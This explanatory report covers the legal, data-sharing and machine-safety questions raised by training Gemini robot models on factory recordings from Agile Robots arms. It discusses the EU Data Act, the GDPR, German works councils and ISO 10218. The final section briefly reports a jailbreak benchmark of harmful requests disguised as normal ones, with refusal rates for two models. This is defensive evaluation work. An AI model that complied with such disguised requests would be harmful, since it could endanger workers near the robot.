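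Detecting a fall in failures from 4% to 2% would take about 1,100 cycles per version, so a test of three versions would need about 3,300 cycles, or about seven shifts at one station and less than one shift at ten. A smaller difference between the second and third versions would take longer to detect, as would any difference once failures are rare, so the partners would do best to run the test during the first pilot.

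## Who may use the data, and what must be checked before a retrained model runs on a line?

An EU factory owner has to agree by contract before Agile Robots can train on recordings from the owner's robots or pass them to DeepMind. Workers who appear in the recordings have separate rights. A retrained model doesn't automatically need a new safety assessment when it returns to the factory. Whether it needs one depends largely on whether people's safety relies on the model, which is why engineers usually use a separate controller to keep people safe.

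### One recording and its four parties

Suppose an Agile Robots arm running a Gemini model jams a connector at a car-parts plant in Germany. A worker takes over by remote control, frees the connector and seats it. The 20-second recording, like those of other corrections, is very useful for training, but several parties have a say in whether DeepMind can train on it.

| Step | What has to be in place |
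|---|---|
| The robot records the station and the worker | A legal basis under data protection law, and the works council's agreement if the plant has one |
| Agile Robots copies the recording | A contract with the plant that covers this use |
| Agile Robots sends it to DeepMind | The plant's agreement to the transfer |
| DeepMind trains a model on it | A contract with Agile Robots that stays within what the plant allowed |

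Agile Robots' March announcement contains no terms on customers' data, but the law determines much of what such terms can be.

### When may a robot maker use a customer's data?

The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, meaning machines that collect data about their use or surroundings and can send it elsewhere. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) uses a factory's robots as an example and treats the manufacturing company as their "user". The "data holder" is whoever controls access to the data, typically the machine's maker. Here the plant would be the user and Agile Robots probably the data holder. The Commission's answers are not its official position, but they cover cases the Act leaves vague.

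Joint angles and torques clearly fall under the Act because they are measurements of physical quantities. Video is less obvious because the Act excludes creative content. The maker of an ordinary digital camera, for example, doesn't have to share its owner's films. But the European Commission includes images from cameras that work as sensors, such as those that trigger a car's emergency brake, and a robot's cameras fit that description. Labels that DeepMind adds later, such as scores for each action, probably don't fall under the Act, which excludes information that companies derive with complex proprietary software.

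Article 4(13) of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2023) allows a data holder to use non-personal data only under a contract with the user, and Article 4(14) bars the holder from passing such data to third parties except to fulfil that contract. Improving a product is a legitimate purpose if the contract states it openly. However, a general clause about product improvement might not cover sending video to DeepMind, so it would be safer for the contract to name the recipient and mention the training of a shared model.

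The contract requirement also applies to machines sold before September 2025. Before using recordings from its installed systems in the EU, Agile Robots therefore has to sign new contracts or check that the old ones are adequate, unless it has made reasonable efforts to identify a machine's user and failed.

Some pilots might fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't cover prototypes, and a robot that Agile Robots builds and uses in its own factory has no outside user to ask. Robots supplied as a service are harder to classify. A plant that leases a robot is a user, but a plant that pays a contractor for each part the robot places might not be, much as an airline passenger isn't a user of the plane.

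### Why DeepMind has to go through Agile Robots

Article 5 lets a user require the data holder to send the user's data to a third party. The plant could use this right to have its recordings sent to another AI company, but not to DeepMind. The Act excludes "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that the Commission has designated under a separate law, and the Commission designated DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, in September 2023. A gatekeeper may not pay a user to make such a request, and it may not receive data that a user requested and obtained from the data holder.

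Voluntary agreements between gatekeepers and data holders remain lawful, so DeepMind can receive the recording from Agile Robots if the plant has agreed. The partnership would probably work this way anyway.

The access right gives the plant some bargaining power. If it dislikes how Agile Robots and DeepMind use its recordings, it can have copies sent to a competitor of DeepMind that isn't a gatekeeper. That company is not allowed to use them to build a competing robot. Training a competing model appears to be allowed, since the Act restricts competing connected products but not competing related services, though a VLA built into a robot could be hard to classify as one or the other.

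### What happens to trade secrets?

A few seconds of video can show an unreleased part, the design of a fixture and the speed of a line. Thousands of recordings would also show how often the process fails. Article 4(13) of the Act prohibits the data holder from using the data to learn about a user's finances, assets or production methods in a way that could undermine the user's position in its own market. One of the Act's examples is a company that uses what it knows about a customer's performance against that customer in price negotiations.

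It is unclear whether training a model can break this rule. A policy that has learned to push in a connector hasn't obviously learned anything about the plant. But if the plant's engineers have found an unusual way to fit a stiff rubber seal, and the next base model uses the same method for a competitor, the plant could reasonably argue that this undermines its position.

Agile Robots might not be able to remove that risk by getting signed permission. Article 5(6), a similar rule that protects third parties who receive data, makes an exception if the third party gives permission, but Article 4(13) does not. Article 7(2) also makes contract terms that reduce the user's rights non-binding.

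The Act's detailed procedure for trade secrets mostly protects the company that has to hand over data. If the plant asked for torque readings that reveal how Agile Robots' controllers work, Agile Robots would have to identify the secrets and try to agree on safeguards with the plant. If they couldn't agree, Agile Robots could withhold the data but would have to notify the national authority. It could refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it showed that disclosure was highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards.

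Protection of the plant's secrets depends more on its contracts and on general trade-secret law, which covers information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the plant sends video without strict confidentiality terms to a company that also serves competitors, it could weaken that protection.

The EU is considering changes to the procedure in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the proposal would drop the "exceptional circumstances" condition and lower the standard from "highly likely" damage to "likely". It would also add a ground for refusal where secrets could reach companies based in, or controlled from, non-EU countries with weaker protection. In a draft opinion, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) tried to keep refusal as a last resort.

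The Council of the EU (2026) reported that governments had gone through five compromise texts by June. According to an industry letter cited in *Regulating Data*, a newsletter from Simmons & Simmons (2026), the Parliament was not expected to have a negotiating position before early 2027, so the first pilots will probably start under the existing wording. The disputed changes concern refusing a request for data, and wouldn't by themselves let Agile Robots use a plant's recordings without a contract.

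### The workers on camera

The plant can't sign away the rights of the worker who freed the connector. If the Data Act conflicts with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the GDPR takes precedence. The plant, Agile Robots and DeepMind each need a legal basis for handling personal data. Consent is a weak basis at work, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. An employer would more likely claim a legitimate interest in the recording, which it would have to weigh against the worker's interests. Further rules apply to sending the recording outside the EU.

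Blurring faces may not be enough to make a recording anonymous. A wrist camera may show only a pair of gloves, but if the file includes the station and the time, anyone with the shift roster can look up the worker's name. Engineers could remove the exact time, but that would make it harder to match the recording to a test result or a batch of parts.

German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have a stronger right. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long applied this to equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can also call in an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system.

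A robot that records interventions can also monitor workers, because its files show who stepped in, how long they took and whether the correction worked. The best recordings for training are therefore also the most sensitive for workers. A works agreement could ban their use in appraisals, limit how long the plant keeps them and require blurring before they leave the site. Plants that negotiate this before installing cameras will avoid having to discard recordings later.

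The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists a new definition of "personal data" among the proposed changes to the GDPR, along with model contract terms for using machine data. A narrower definition would make blurred recordings easier to share, but it wouldn't change a works council's rights, which come from German labour law.

### Who gains from sharing?

DeepMind has the most to gain from pooling recordings, because motion transfer could make each robot partner's data useful to the others. Recordings from Agile Robots' arms could therefore improve a humanoid that competes with its Agile ONE. Agile Robots could ask DeepMind to keep its data separate for a time, or to give it early access to the resulting model.

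Agile Robots also trains its own foundation model, so it has a reason to keep the best recordings. But if the robot was running Gemini, the recorded actions are Gemini's output, and training another model on them would partly copy Gemini, a technique called distillation. DeepMind might want to forbid that. The human corrections don't raise this problem and would be useful to both companies.

A manufacturer can be better off keeping its data to itself while others share theirs. Suppose ten plants each record 100 useful failures a month, and a failure from another plant is worth a tenth as much as one of its own. If all ten share, each plant gets the equivalent of 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 of its own failures. A plant that withholds its recordings, fine-tunes its own copy of the model on them and still buys the shared model also gets 190. If every plant withholds its recordings, each gets only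 100.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out one benefit of sharing. The next base model may already handle a contributing plant's parts, so the plant wouldn't have to fine-tune again after every release. Even so, the partners will probably have to offer contributors something that other customers don't get.

### Possible compromises

| Compromise | What leaves the plant | Cost to the shared model |
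|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on site | Nothing | It learns nothing from the plant |
| Sharing only failures | A small part of the recordings | It lacks matching successes |
| Blurring or cropping | Video without people or secret parts | It loses detail, often around interventions |
| Payment | Whatever the plant agrees to sell | No lost data, but higher costs |

Fine-tuning on site protects the plant best, but it may not be available. Parada said Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can run without an internet connection, so the plant can use the model without sending video anywhere. Training it may still require sending data to DeepMind. In the CLIFT experiment with the earlier on-device model, the researchers had to submit their examples to DeepMind's fine-tuning service. A contract could allow DeepMind to train a copy for the plant and forbid it to use the same examples for the base model, but the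 plant would have to trust DeepMind to comply.

Sharing only failures would greatly reduce the amount of data that leaves the plant. The three-camera station described earlier would record about 86 gigabytes in a 16-hour day. If the robot succeeds 98% of the time and all attempts take equally long, about 1.7 gigabytes of that would be failures. But the phone-packing team's failure search also needs successes to train on, so it would not work with failures alone. The plant could instead share a few matching successes with each failure and still send out only a small fraction of what it records.

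Blurring a person who walks past in the background takes little work and does little harm to the training data. Blurring does more harm when someone corrects the robot at the station, because the person's hand may overlap the part of the image needed for training. Cropping out a secret product could be worse, since the robot is usually handling that product.

The Data Act allows a plant to charge for its data, and payment would keep the recordings intact, but the price is hard to set. A fee per hour would encourage plants to send thousands of nearly identical cycles, and a fee per failure would reward a plant for leaving a worn gripper in place. A discount on the robot or on support would be simpler and would keep the payment between the plant and Agile Robots, outside the restrictions on gatekeepers.

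A customer that later decides against sharing its plant's data may have little recourse. The European Commission notes that the Data Act gives users no general right to have non-personal data deleted, though a contract can provide one. Deleting the files also wouldn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Retraining a base model without one plant's recordings would be expensive, so a customer who cares about this should negotiate what happens to already trained models before the first upload.

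### Does a model update need a new safety assessment?

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a manufacturer to assess a machine's risks, reduce them and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. The company that combines a robot arm, gripper and conveyor into a working cell usually has this duty for the whole cell.

If a machine learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, the regulation requires the manufacturer to involve an independent body in certifying it. This wouldn't normally apply to a VLA that only moves parts, provided that something else protects people. It could apply to a learned system that has to detect a person and stop the robot. It isn't clear how "self-evolving" applies to a model that changes only when engineers install a new version.

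An update triggers a new assessment under the regulation if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Digital changes can qualify as well as physical ones, but all of these conditions have to apply:

- The machine is already on the market or in use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk requires new guards or protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

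Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If a plant installed an unplanned model itself, that could be the plant.

Agile Robots can avoid most of this by planning for updates from the start. Its risk assessment could cover any policy that handles specified parts with a specified gripper, within fixed limits on speed, force and space. The assessment would then cover a new version that drops fewer connectors, but not one that also picks up knives with the same hardware, because a knife can injure someone at a speed that is harmless with a plastic housing. The employer would still have to check that its own workplace risk assessment remained valid.

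The AI Act may add further duties later. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that, under a May 2026 deal, the rules for high-risk AI built into products would apply from 2 August 2028. The negotiations included last-minute proposals to exempt machinery, according to Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026). Robot makers will need to check how the final law treats machinery before they plan for that date.

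### Keeping the safety controller separate

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the people nearby. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet legal requirements. It requires safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, to work with a specified reliability.

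Many robot safety functions have to reach Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this for a learned policy by testing would be almost impossible. By the 3/n rule, it would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years for one robot running day and night. A fleet of 100 robots working 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, would need seven and a half years, and would have to start again with every retrained version.

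Engineers therefore usually use a learned policy to generate movements and a separate certified safety controller, with its own sensors, to check whether the robot may carry them out. The controller monitors simple quantities, such as speed, joint position and the distance to the nearest person, and stops the arm if one of them crosses a limit. These checks don't require an understanding of the task. Engineers can calculate the controller's failure rate from its components.

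A simplified formula for the minimum distance between a person and a moving robot shows why the separation helps with updates:

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + b.

Here vₕ is the person's walking speed, vᵣ is the robot's top speed, tᵣ is the system's reaction time, tₛ is the robot's stopping time, and b is the robot's braking distance. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a robot speed of 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, S is 1.1 metres. A real design adds margins for measurement errors and outstretched arms. The formula doesn't depend on the policy, so the distance stays valid after an update as long as the safety controller enforces the same top speed and the robot carries the same load.

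The separation doesn't cover every hazard. A distance sensor can't distinguish a sponge from a blade in the gripper, or detect a badly seated connector that could later fail in a customer's car. Stopping is also harder for a two-legged humanoid, which may fall on someone if the controller cuts its power, than for an arm bolted to a table. This is another reason for the partners to start with the Franka arms.

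### How safe are DeepMind's models?

DeepMind's physical safety results show progress but fall far short of the evidence a safety function needs. DeepMind reported gains in safe task completion for version 2.5, but these are hard to judge without the starting rates. If the 43% gain near people is relative, it could mean a rise from 35% to 50% or from 65% to 93%.

The guidance step behind these gains could still reduce lost time on a factory line. If it steers the arm away from a person early, the safety controller has to stop the robot less often. The plant would not have to rely on the guidance to prevent injuries.

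DeepMind's reasoning model is closer to the legal boundary for safety functions. Parada wrote that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close, which he called a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on tests of detecting people and following safety instructions. The model's stop is an extra precaution if a laser scanner and a certified controller already protect the worker. If the plant removes the scanner and relies on the model, the model performs a safety function, and each update becomes much harder to approve.

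DeepMind also tests whether its models refuse harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of these prompts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). These scores are for the models that reason about a task and don't measure how safely the version 2.5 VLA moves. On a production line with a fixed instruction, a robot arm moving unexpectedly is probably a more common danger than a worker trying to trick the robot.
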